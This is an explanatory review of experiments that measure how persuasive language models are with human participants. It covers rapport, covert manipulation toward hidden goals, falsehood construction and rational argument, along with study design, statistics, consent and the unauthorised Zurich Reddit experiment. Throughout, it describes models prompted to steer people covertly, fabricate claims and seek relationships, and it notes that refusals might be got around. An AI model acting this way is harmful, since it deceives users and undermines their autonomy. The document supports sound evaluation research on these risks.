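# Measuring How Persuasive Language Models Are with Human Participants: Rapport, Covert Manipulation, Falsehoods and Rational Argument

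## What the four measures are and why they are kept apart

Persuasion is the attempt to change what another person believes, feels or does by communicating with them. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can attempt this in conversation, and researchers have tried to measure how good they are at it. In the usual experiment, people talk with a model, and researchers record their views or choices before and after, then compare the results with those of people who did something else. The party trying to persuade is called the persuader, and the person they are trying to persuade is the persuadee.

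A single persuasiveness score doesn't show how a model persuaded people, because persuasion can involve very different methods. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) defines persuasion as an intentional effort to influence opinions, beliefs or behaviour through communication that appeals to a person's decision-making, and includes both honest argument and manipulation. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes persuasion as a loose family of abilities, including relationship-building and deception.

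### An investment recommendation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that researchers at Google DeepMind built around a financial choice. Participants believed they were testing an AI-driven investment platform. They split a hypothetical sum ($1,000 in the American version) between a low-risk fund and a high-risk one, aiming for the largest profit over five years. Some then chatted with a model that the researchers had instructed to promote one of the funds, and afterwards everyone chose a split again.

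A participant who starts with 60% in the steady fund and ends with 30% could have been persuaded in several ways. She might have gone along with the chatbot because she liked it, after it asked about her plans and praised her caution. It might have served a goal she knew nothing about, such as an instruction from the platform's owner to fill the risky fund, and hurried her with talk of an offer about to close. It might have invented ten years of high returns for the risky fund. Or it might have laid out both funds' past gains and losses, explained what the difference could mean over five years, and left her to check the figures. The recorded shift is 30 percentage points in every case, but she and any regulator have good reason to care how it happened.

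Each version needs its own measure. Rapport is a person's liking for, trust in or sense of connection with a conversation partner. Researchers measure it by asking people how they feel about the model or by tracking whether they come back to it. Covert manipulation is influence towards a hidden goal that bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason about a choice, and researchers measure how far the choice moves towards that goal. Falsehood construction is the production of false claims, with supporting detail, that a person comes to believe, and researchers measure belief in the claim. Rational persuasion is influence through reasons and evidence that the person can inspect and reject. Researchers usually measure how much the person's agreement with a stated position changes.

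### Rational persuasion, manipulation and deception

Much of this vocabulary comes from philosophy, and El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) adapted it to AI-generated text in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. Their broadest term is influence, which includes coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Coercion uses irresistible incentives, such as a threat of violence. Exploitation takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion shapes a belief or action in a way the person could at least in theory resist.

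Persuasion can be rational or manipulative. Both kinds of output are likely to convince people to shape, reinforce or change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Rationally persuasive outputs do this by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative outputs do it by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics (the shortcuts people use in deciding) or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's autonomy or the quality of the decision. For example, people weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, so a chatbot that describes the steady fund only in terms of what the customer stands to lose can exploit a heuristic without saying anything false. Following earlier work in bioethics, El-Sayed and colleagues also separate manipulation that escapes conscious evaluation from manipulation that works openly, by stirring up a fear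 or desire strong enough to override the person's judgement.

Akbulut and colleagues kept this scheme but tightened its definitions for measurement. In their version, rational persuasion requires transparent goals and succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the persuadee's scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately circumvents the persuadee's capacity to reason. Deception is a form of manipulation in which the persuader deliberately causes false beliefs. Other forms, such as playing on someone's guilt, can work without any false belief.

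"Deliberately" is an awkward word to apply to a language model. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, review the dispute over whether such systems have beliefs or intentions, and describe ways around it. Researchers can count any output that produces false beliefs as deceptive, but this groups accidental errors with lies told on instruction. Or they can look at the pattern of behaviour, and call a system strategically deceptive if it can give a true answer but gives a false one when instructions or rewards favour doing so. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) treats manipulation as a property of outputs and makes no claim about what the model intends. Experiments with human participants mostly avoid the problem, because the researchers write the model's instructions and know what goal they gave it. The problem returns when someone uses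 the results to predict what a model will do without such instructions.

The distinction between methods matters morally because people can be harmed by how someone persuades them as well as by the result. El-Sayed and colleagues call these process harm and outcome harm. If a chatbot frightens an investor into buying a fund, she suffers process harm even if the fund does well, because the chatbot interfered with her ability to decide for herself. If she loses her savings, she also suffers outcome harm. On this account, rational persuasion does no process harm but can still cause outcome harm. They give the example of sound advice to eat more healthily that leads to an eating disorder. However, they count arguments in a language or jargon that the listener cannot follow as manipulation disguised as reasoning.

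Akbulut and colleagues use the frequency of the model's manipulative tactics as a proxy for process harm, and changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm. Belief change is a loose proxy because a participant who moves imaginary money between invented funds loses nothing, and research ethics rule out an experiment in which she would. The legal test is stricter. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

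### Where the categories overlap

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. They describe a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about his body. Jones and Bergen point to a harder case, the persuader who selects facts to support one side. Every advocate does this, and all three conditions of the DeepMind experiment involved it. Even the comparison group, which did not use the chatbot, read material that favoured one fund.

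Jones and Bergen use "persuasion" as the umbrella term, partly because a model instructed to change someone's opinion is likely to mix rational and manipulative methods. Other writers reserve the word for honest methods. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, contrasts persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, with manipulation, which deceives them instead. He notes that people easily conflate the two. Headlines about "persuasive AI" may therefore concern quite different findings.

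Rapport is relevant to the other three measures because it makes other kinds of influence easier. People listen more readily to good arguments from someone they trust, and the same trust makes them easier to manipulate. El-Sayed and colleagues trace rapport to features such as politeness, flattery, mirroring and statements that suggest a relationship. Such behaviour, which encourages people to treat a model as a social partner, is called relationship-seeking. El-Sayed and colleagues rank trust and rapport in the middle of their list of mechanisms by risk of harm, below deception and above personalisation. They see some risk even in a friendly chat, because a chatbot that professes feelings gives the impression of an inner life they believe it doesn't have.

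The four measures overlap. Falsehood construction is part of manipulation, and one covertly manipulative conversation may contain warmth, a lie and several good arguments. The measures differ in the task researchers set and what they record, though even the outcome scale can be the same. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had people talk with a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The model was instructed to argue either for or against the theory, so the same belief rating measured both the spread of an error and its correction.

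| Measure | What the model has to do | What researchers record about the person | Risk it informs | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapport | Hold a social or personal conversation, with more or less relationship-seeking | Liking, trust and attachment; wish to talk again | Emotional dependence, and bonds that leave people open to manipulation | Whether the person would believe a claim or take an action because of the bond |
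| Covert manipulation | Steer the person towards an option without revealing that goal | Movement of beliefs or choices towards the hidden goal | Hidden commercial or political steering | Which tactic moved the person, or whether ordinary good reasons did |
| Falsehood construction | Make a false claim convincing | Belief in the claim before and after, sometimes again after a correction | Disinformation and fraud | How often the model would mislead people without an instruction to do so |
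| Rational persuasion | Argue for a position with reasons and evidence | Agreement before and after, against a comparison group | Political persuasion on a large scale | Whether the arguments were true, or whether the person weighed them |

### The UK AI Security Institute's division

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has a similar scheme. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about her team's work there, Gausen defines influence as convincing someone to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not have. She divides it into three capabilities. Deception is misinforming a user deliberately and strategically. Persuasion is directly convincing users to adopt beliefs or take actions. Relationship-seeking is producing outputs, such as emotional mirroring, that encourage users to treat the model as a social partner.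 Gausen stresses that the three often occur together. For example, a system may lie to win someone over, or use the rapport it has built to persuade them more effectively.

Gausen's categories match the four measures closely but not exactly. Her "persuasion" does not separate argument from manipulation. Her "deception" includes falsehood construction, but her team has also used the term for games in which a model tries to extract a secret. Relationship-seeking is something the model does, and it can try hard without making the person feel rapport. The talk has no separate heading for hidden goals, but the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* does. It lists three risks for human studies: overt persuasion, deception and manipulation; para-social relationships (one-sided emotional bonds with an AI system or character); and imperceptible influence for commercial or political ends.

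Gausen also sets out five ways to evaluate influence, roughly in order of complexity and cost. Refusal benchmarks test whether a model complies when asked to influence people in unacceptable ways. Automated conversations pair the model with a simulated user over many turns. In red teaming, experts attack the model to see what they can make it do. Usage monitoring analyses chat logs after release. Randomised controlled trials have real people talk with the model, and Gausen calls them the gold standard for measuring effects on people.

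She argues that influence depends on things a transcript does not contain, including how susceptible a person is, what they already believed, and the setting in which they read the message. Effects can also build up over repeated conversations. Refusal benchmarks and simulated conversations are the most common tests because developers can run them regularly, but they mainly examine the model's side of the exchange. An evaluator who finds a persuasive-looking argument in a model's response still does not know whether it would persuade anyone.

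Some researchers would not put human trials first. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, researchers at FAR.AI measure whether models try to persuade, because human experiments are expensive and, on harmful topics, hard to justify ethically. They add that an attempt that appears to fail may still plant a doubt, or may work on a kind of vulnerable person absent from the sample. El-Sayed and colleagues likewise recommend automated tests as the main tool, with human experiments to check that the automated scores reflect real human judgement. The objection to human trials seems decisive for the worst topics, because researchers cannot ethically assign people to a conversation that urges them towards a serious crime. On those topics they can measure little more than whether the model tries. For choices about money, health or politics, they can run human trials, and they would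 learn little about a model's effect from its attempts alone.

### Attempts, effects and how to read the numbers

Propensity is how often a model uses a given kind of influence under stated instructions. Akbulut and colleagues measured it as the share of the model's responses that contained at least one of eight manipulative cues. These cues are tactics such as appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency, which another language model counted in the transcripts. Efficacy is how much the model's influence changes beliefs or actions relative to a comparison group. Akbulut and colleagues call theirs "persuasive" efficacy because sound arguments in a chat may change a person's mind as much as the cues do. They found that propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. Willingness also affects the scores, because a model may score low by declining the task, as Dementaviciute and colleagues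 point out in their comparison of automated tests.

Measuring efficacy requires a fair comparison. Random assignment lets chance decide which participants talk with the model, so the groups differ systematically only in what the researchers gave them. The control condition is what the comparison group gets instead of a conversation. In the DeepMind study, about a third of the participants read a set of cards, while the rest talked with the model under one of two sets of instructions. Because the cards also favoured one option, the study measured the effect of a conversation compared with one-sided reading, which may well be smaller than its effect compared with no information at all.

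A percentage point (pp) is a difference of one on a 0–100 scale or between two percentages, and the two uses are easy to confuse. A 10 pp change can mean that average agreement with a policy rises from 50 to 60 on a scale, perhaps because everyone agrees with it slightly more. It can also mean that the share of people who support the policy rises from 50% to 60%, a net gain of one supporter for every ten people.

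Some studies report odds ratios instead. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who show it divided by the number who do not. The odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another, so 1 means no difference. Suppose 30 of 100 people in the control group switch to the risky fund and 39 of 100 switch after talking with the chatbot. The odds are 30/70 and 39/61, and dividing the second by the first gives about 1.5. A rise from 2 in 100 people to 3 in 100 also gives about 1.5, so it helps to look for the underlying percentages.

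A 95% confidence interval shows how much a result could be due to chance in who was sampled. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed the interval the same way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For the 30 and 39 switchers, the interval is roughly 0.8 to 2.7. It includes 1, so an experiment of that size could not rule out that the chatbot made no difference. With 1,000 people in each group and the same shares switching, the interval narrows to about 1.2 to 1.8.

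## Designing the experiment: comparison groups, participants, outcomes and ethics

In many experiments on AI persuasion, researchers collect ratings before and after the conversation and may also offer participants a chance to act, for example by signing a petition. At the end, they explain what the study was really about, which is called debriefing.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, followed all of these steps in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Participants rated a petition and the organisation behind it on seven-point scales, chatted with a model for two to ten turns, and rated both again. They could then sign the petition and direct some money to the organisation. Other teams have made different choices at each step, some of which greatly affect the size of the result.

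### Measuring the starting attitude

People's views on an issue usually differ far more than a ten-minute chat changes them. If researchers measure each person's view beforehand, they can remove most of that variation and detect a much smaller effect. They can also choose which side the model argues with each person. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, had a chatbot argue against each participant's existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone.

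The drawback is that the first question reveals the topic. A participant who rates a policy and then talks to a chatbot arguing for it can guess what the researchers want to know. She may also repeat her first answer to seem consistent.

Starting views near the end of the scale cause another problem, because someone who already agrees at 95 out of 100 can move up by only five points. This ceiling effect makes the measured persuasive effect shrink as starting agreement rises. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that models' lead over human persuaders was 8.7 pp on a 0–100 scale at the 25th percentile of starting agreement, and 3.7 pp at the 75th. They suggest that a lack of room to move may explain part of the difference. Arguing against each person's existing view mostly avoids the problem, but the result then provides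 little evidence about how people respond to arguments for what they already think.

The scoring rule also affects which changes in belief are counted. Akbulut and colleagues recorded whether participants who started on the opposite side of 50 from the model's goal crossed that midpoint. For everyone else, they recorded whether the participant moved further in the direction of the goal. Under this rule, a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip in belief, but a move from 5 to 45 doesn't.

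### Choosing the comparison group

In the petition experiments, the control group also chatted with a model, but about a neutral topic such as antibiotics or artificial sweeteners. Both groups therefore spent time typing to a chatbot, and the main difference between them was the persuasion. This is a good control for testing whether a persuasive conversation changes minds at all, but it can't show whether the conversation works better than a leaflet.

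The static cards in the DeepMind study suit that second question, but they make some results easy to misread. In the health task, participants chose between two food supplements. One group talked with a model that had a hidden goal but no instruction to use manipulative tactics, and its members were less likely to strengthen their existing preference than people who read the cards. This may only mean that the cards were more convincing, not that the model put people off their initial choice.

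A third option is to compare the model with human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the same AI conversations with both a neutral chat and human persuaders. In their first experiment, the models raised agreement by about 13 points more than the neutral chat did, 8.2 points more than ordinary people recruited online, and 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters. The human comparison is the useful one for deciding whether AI persuades better than the people a campaign could already hire. But the result depends on which people took part and the conditions they worked under. For example, the debaters typed replies of about 54 words, while the models' replies averaged 294.

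Velez and colleagues compared hidden and open persuasion in one experiment. For eight weeks, the main control group used an ordinary AI assistant, while a second group used an assistant with hidden instructions to argue about universal basic income (UBI) when the subject came up naturally. A third group used the ordinary assistant for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Until that conversation, the third group served as extra controls, and a check found that it differed from the main control group by only 0.009 standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely people's answers spread. The hidden arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 SD and the single open conversation by 0.36 SD. Because the issue, the questions and the pool of participants were the same, the tenfold difference must come mainly from how the persuasion was delivered.

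### Writing the model's instructions

One fixed prompt is easy for other researchers to reuse, but the result applies only to that prompt. In their first petition experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared fixed prompts with persuasion prompts that the software drew at random from a pool of 200. A fixed prompt that told the model to supply information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for the random prompts. A team that tried only one approach could therefore report an effect that differed almost threefold depending on which it chose.

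The average over many prompts is closer to how persuasive a model is when many different people use it, while the result for the best prompt is closer to what a determined campaign could achieve after some testing.

### Recruiting paid panels or ordinary users

Most studies recruit from online panels such as Prolific, where the petition experiments paid about £12 an hour. Panels provide responses quickly, and the first of those experiments collected 8,000 usable ones in six days. But panel participants are paid for their attention, which a persuader outside the laboratory would have to attract.

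Velez and colleagues tried to get closer to ordinary use. They emailed registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, built an assistant with web search and voice, and gave people four weeks to get used to it before the persuasion began. After five weeks, only a third of the hidden-persuasion group had come across UBI, though the researchers had expected nearly everyone to. They then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, and exposure rose to 60% by the end. They made both changes for every group, which kept the comparison fair but made the platform a little less like a normal one. Participants were also being paid for at least ten conversations a week, which already set the study apart from ordinary use.

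The analysis included the 40% who never saw an argument about UBI. This approach, called intention-to-treat, compares people by the group they were assigned to, whatever happened afterwards. Leaving those people out would have given a misleading answer, because people who chat about jobs and money probably differ from people who don't.

### Disclosing or concealing the AI and its aim

Researchers also have to decide what to tell participants about their partner. Some evidence suggests that people argue back less when they believe the partner is an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that Tomaino and Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a partner who tried to change their mind. The researchers told some participants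 that the partner was a chatbot and others that it was another participant. A language model wrote the replies in both cases, so the conditions differed only in what participants were told.

People who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed openly less often. They used fewer negations and fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own view. They also changed their minds more. Tomaino explains this by saying that people enjoy winning someone over and see little chance of doing so with an AI. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable, and many thought its position was effectively hard-coded. Arguing back makes people think of more reasons for what they already believe, which strengthens the belief, while people who don't argue back mostly hear the other side.

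Tomaino reports further experiments that fit this account. The AI label's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading it. The advantage disappeared when participants received a one-way message that they couldn't answer.

Other findings are mixed. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* covers a study in which 955 people talked with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory or another doubtful belief they held. Their belief fell whether or not they recognised the model as an AI. Those conversations had only two rounds, which left less time for arguing, and they concerned facts more than tastes. PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality* describes a debate experiment in which about 75% of people facing GPT-4 correctly guessed that it was an AI, and those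 who believed they were debating an AI shifted more. But these people made their own guesses, so whatever made them suspect an AI may also have made them agree. Stanford (2025) reports research by Lu and Tormala in which people were more open to opposing views when they thought the message came from an AI. This seems to conflict with Tomaino's result for one-way messages, although people can be open to a view without adopting it.

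To compare how persuasively people and models write, it makes sense to conceal which one participants are talking to, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in their comparison with experts. Many participants may have guessed anyway, because the models sent long replies almost instantly. Researchers who want to measure how much a chatbot influences people who know what it is should tell participants that they are talking to one. Tomaino's results suggest that the effect could be larger when participants know.

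Researchers also have to decide whether to tell participants the aim of the conversation. In the petition experiments, the model had instructions to persuade people without revealing that it was doing so. If people know the aim, some will resist it and others will oblige. Hiding it makes their reactions more natural, but it is a deception that the researchers have to justify and later explain.

### Measuring again and offering an action

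Participants usually give their second rating straight after the conversation, when they are most likely to give the answer they think the researcher wants. A control group that chats about a neutral topic, such as antibiotics, doesn't remove this error, because those participants can't tell which answer about nuclear weapons the researcher wants. Participants who have just heard a case for disarmament can guess, and if they adjust their ratings to please the researcher, the difference between the groups will look like persuasion. Comparing two persuaders who argue for the same position is safer, because both groups get the same clue about which answer is wanted.

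A later follow-up helps distinguish persuasion from politeness, because people have less reason to keep up a polite answer for months. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants 5 to 10 months later, and 2,782 rated their attitudes again. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The researchers argue that inattention or a wish to please can't easily explain an effect that lasts this long. That seems right for the 1.9 pp that lasted, but the 11 pp that disappeared could have been real persuasion that faded, politeness, or a mix of both.

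Researchers can also ask participants to do something that requires a small commitment. In the petition experiments, people who wanted to sign had to go to a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation. Someone who only wants to be agreeable can do so more easily by moving a slider. A real action also comes closer to what campaigns, advertisers and fraudsters want. The belief scale is still worth keeping because it records small changes that a yes-or-no decision misses. It cannot replace the action, though, since the conditions that changed opinions most in those experiments were not the ones that produced the most signatures.

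### How many participants a study needs

A common formula gives the number of people needed in each of two groups of equal size:

n per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

Here δ is the difference the researchers want to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. The 1.96 comes from the usual threshold for statistical significance, a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of finding a difference of size δ if it exists.

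Suppose answers on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 15 after the researchers adjust for starting attitude. The number of people they need per group is 2 × 2.8² × 15², or 3,528, divided by the square of the difference they want to detect. They need about 36 people per group to detect a 10-point effect and 882 to detect a 2-point difference between two models.

Adjusting for starting attitude saves a lot of money because the study needs fewer participants. If raw answers have a standard deviation of 25 and correlate at 0.8 with the starting answers, the adjustment reduces the standard deviation to 25 × √(1 − 0.8²), which is 15. Without it, the same study would need almost three times as many people. Studies that measure yes-or-no actions need even more people. If about half of the participants sign a petition, for example, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points.

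| Outcome | People per group for a 10-point difference | For 5 points | For 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 scale, adjusted for starting attitude (σ = 15) | 36 | 142 | 882 |
| 0–100 scale, unadjusted (σ = 25) | 98 | 392 | 2,450 |
| Yes-or-no action that about half take (σ = 50) | 392 | 1,568 | 9,800 |

So a fairly small study can show that a model persuades people, but ranking two good models takes a large one. The second petition experiment had a target of 1,000 people for each of eight persuasion strategies, plus 2,000 controls. By the same formula, 1,000 people per group is enough to detect a difference of about 6 percentage points in signing if half of people sign. The strategies' estimated effects ranged from 16.2 to 23.7 points, a spread of 7.5. The experiment could therefore show that every strategy worked, but it couldn't rank most of them.

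The formula also assumes that conversations are independent. In the study of expert persuaders, 56 debaters held 1,030 conversations, and each debater's conversations reflect that person's strengths and habits. By adding conversations with the same debaters, researchers would learn more about those 56 people but not much more about debaters in general. The study's statistical model allowed for this.

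### Dropout, refusals and half-hearted arguments

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but they can become less comparable if people drop out. Suppose a chatbot would move half of 100 participants by 10 points and the other half not at all, for an average effect of 5 points. If 20 of the unmoved participants get annoyed and quit, the average among the remaining 80 is 6.25 points, even though the chatbot is no more persuasive.

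The first check is whether more people quit in one group than in another. In the petition experiments, 4.0% and 2.9% of participants dropped out after assignment, with no evidence that the rate depended on the model or the strategy. Long studies lose more people. Velez and colleagues lost about 19%, with 2,566 of the 3,160 people they assigned to groups completing the final survey. If dropout rates differ between groups, researchers can give more weight to remaining participants who resemble those who quit, or calculate how much the result would change under pessimistic assumptions about the people who quit.

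A model may also refuse to argue for its assigned position. The participant then reads a refusal instead of an argument, which lowers the average effect for a reason unrelated to the quality of the model's arguments. Researchers can detect this only by reading or classifying the transcripts. It is best to keep these conversations in the main analysis and report the refusal rate beside it. The low score is then accurate for the model as tested, but the model might be much more persuasive if someone found a way around the refusals.

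A less obvious failure is delivering the two sides of an argument unevenly. In the eight-week experiment, the assistant brought up UBI in an average of 3.0 conversations per person when it was supposed to argue in favour, and 1.8 when it was supposed to argue against. Its arguments against also often began by conceding that the policy had benefits. The effect was larger on opponents whom it argued towards UBI (0.057 SD) than on supporters whom it argued away from it (0.022 SD). Uneven delivery is a better explanation for this difference than stubbornness among supporters, because the single open conversation moved supporters more than opponents.

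### Preregistration

The more outcomes, models and subgroups an experiment compares, the more likely it is that some difference will look real by chance. Akbulut and colleagues ran eight main tests in each of three domains. If there were no real differences, one or two of those 24 tests would probably still pass the 5% threshold, so they used a stricter one. Readers can make that adjustment only if they know how many tests the researchers ran. If a team tries twenty analyses and publishes only the one that worked, the result looks much stronger than it is.

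Preregistration is the usual remedy. Before collecting data, researchers file a dated plan on a site such as AsPredicted or the Open Science Framework. The plan typically states the main outcome, the number of participants, the rules for excluding people and the planned analysis. Researchers can still explore the data, but readers can see which results came from the plan. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), for instance, preregisters three of its four studies separately and describes all results from the other as exploratory.

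Researchers can test an unplanned finding by preregistering the analysis for a later experiment, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. In their first petition experiment, effects on opinions and effects on signing weren't correlated. They hadn't planned that analysis, so the result could have been a fluke. They preregistered it for the second experiment, which had new participants and strategies, and found the same thing.

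An analysis planned in advance can still produce weak evidence. The eight-week effect of 0.034 SD was statistically significant on a one-sided test, which counts only evidence in the predicted direction. Its 95% confidence interval ran from almost zero to 0.069. The estimate that hidden persuasion would shift a vote on UBI by 1 percentage point came from an analysis that Velez and colleagues say they added later.

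### Consent, deception and debriefing

Informed consent is difficult in persuasion studies because a full explanation at the start can spoil the result. Most researchers therefore tell participants that they are leaving something out. In the consent form for *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of chatbots with hidden incentives, the researchers told participants that they would be talking to an AI and that they would not be given every detail in advance. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the incentive, asked participants how morally wrong it was, and debriefed them fully. In the conspiracy experiments, researchers warned participants beforehand that some information might be inaccurate. Before participants left, the researchers gave a structured correction to everyone the model had tried to convince of a conspiracy theory.

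Debriefing works only if participants take it in, so the DeepMind team used a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. Debriefing can correct a false claim, but it doesn't by itself remove a participant's signature from a real petition.

Ethics review also varies. The survey experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) were approved by bodies at Oxford, MIT and the UK AI Security Institute. Review boards at Yale and Columbia classified the eight-week experiment as exempt, a US category for low-risk research.

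The best-known failure took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum had over 3.8 million members, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. Researchers from the University of Zurich used AI-run accounts to post more than 1,700 comments there without the members' or moderators' knowledge. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* dates the experiment from November 2024 to March 2025.

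The deception went beyond omitting an AI label. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the moderators describe accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers also had a model infer members' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting histories. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the prompt for this task falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. The researchers said they had used only broad characteristics. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* points out that this didn't fully match their preregistration, which included instructions to use personal information to make the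 arguments more persuasive.

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify the experiment. They said that disclosing the AI would have made the study impossible and that they had checked every comment for harmful content. The university's ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" beforehand. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. After the moderators complained, the lead researcher received a formal warning. The university at first said that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. By the end of April 2025, Reddit was preparing formal legal demands, and the researchers had decided not to publish.

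The point about disclosure has some merit, because labelling each comment would have changed what the study measured, as Tomaino's experiments suggest. But people can consent to a study without being told which partner is an AI. Tomaino and Jung told people who were already in an experiment that they were talking to a human when they weren't. Velez and colleagues hid the assistant's persuasive aim for eight weeks from people who had signed up to use their platform and were paid for it. Such a design would have had a drawback for the Zurich team, because people who know they are in a study may read more warily. Even without participants' consent, the team could have tested whether AI can change minds without having a model claim to have survived a rape. It could also have approached the moderators, who told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who asked first.

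Individual consent wouldn't have covered everyone affected. Many people read a forum thread without posting, and the forum depends on members believing that they are arguing with other people. Sara Gilbert, who directs a Cornell University research lab on online communities, asked whether members would keep trusting that they were. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the released comments, argues that research guidelines built around individual consent may miss this kind of harm. It suggests that future rules may need to require researchers to consult the community and disclose AI authorship, and to ban invented identities in places where people come to deliberate. The University of Zurich told 404 Media that its ethics committee would review such projects more strictly and coordinate with online communities before an experiment begins.

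## Measuring rapport: liking, trust and attachment

Studies of rapport may measure a rating after one chat, attachment over weeks, or compliance with a later request, and each outcome needs its own study design. A person may enjoy ten minutes with a chatbot and never think of it again, or find it dull by the third week and still miss it when it is gone. Neither reaction necessarily makes them more likely to install an app because the chatbot asked.

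Researchers can measure closeness by randomly assigning people to partners, letting them chat once and asking how close they feel. To measure attachment, they have to keep people in their assigned groups for weeks and repeat the same questions, because a single rating can't show whether a bond is growing or fading. To find out whether rapport makes people comply, they have to vary the rapport and then make the same request of everyone.

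### Closeness after one conversation

In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) adapted a procedure psychologists designed to make strangers feel close quickly. Two partners answer the same series of questions and read each other's answers. In the first of two studies, 322 students in Germany believed they were doing this with another student. Some got small-talk questions, and others got personal ones, for example about their most treasured memory.

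The partner's answers came either from real students, who had written them earlier in a laboratory, or from Google's PaLM 2, which the researchers had prompted to invent six student biographies. Participants rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, where more overlap meant greater closeness. After the personal questions, closeness averaged 4.48 with the AI's answers and 3.85 with the human ones. After small talk, it averaged 3.82 with the AI's answers and 4.33 with the human ones, but this difference could have been due to chance.

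The AI's personal answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people than the human answers did, which the researchers counted as self-disclosure. Participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more. But only six human and six AI partners answered the personal questions, so other differences between the AI and human answers could also have contributed to the closeness. The answers also didn't react to what the participant had written, so the study measured how people respond to a stranger's personal disclosures and provides little evidence about the attentive listening that a live chatbot can offer.

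In the second study, the researchers told another 170 students that their partner was an AI, although about half of them read human answers. The label lowered average closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, and students wrote shorter replies, but closeness still rose by about one point during the AI-labelled conversations. Kleinert and colleagues conclude in their full title that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". The "only" is less certain than it sounds, because although the AI's lead almost disappeared under the AI label, the change in the lead wasn't statistically significant.

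The label had the opposite effect on persuasion in Tomaino and Jung's experiments, where people changed their minds more when they thought they were talking to an AI. The tasks were very different, but the contrast is a reason not to use closeness as a measure of persuasiveness.

Kleinert and colleagues had also planned to measure trust with a game in which participants could send their partner real money. Almost half sent the maximum, which left too little variation to compare the groups, so the researchers dropped the measure.

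### Making one model warmer or colder

The most detailed evidence on attachment comes from a month-long trial that Hannah Kirk led with colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wanted versions of one model that differed in how much they sought a relationship and in as little else as possible.

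The easy way to do this is to write different instructions for each version, but a user can talk a model out of its instructions by asking it to be friendlier or more businesslike. The researchers changed the model's internal processing instead. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers of calculation before it chooses the next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

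steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

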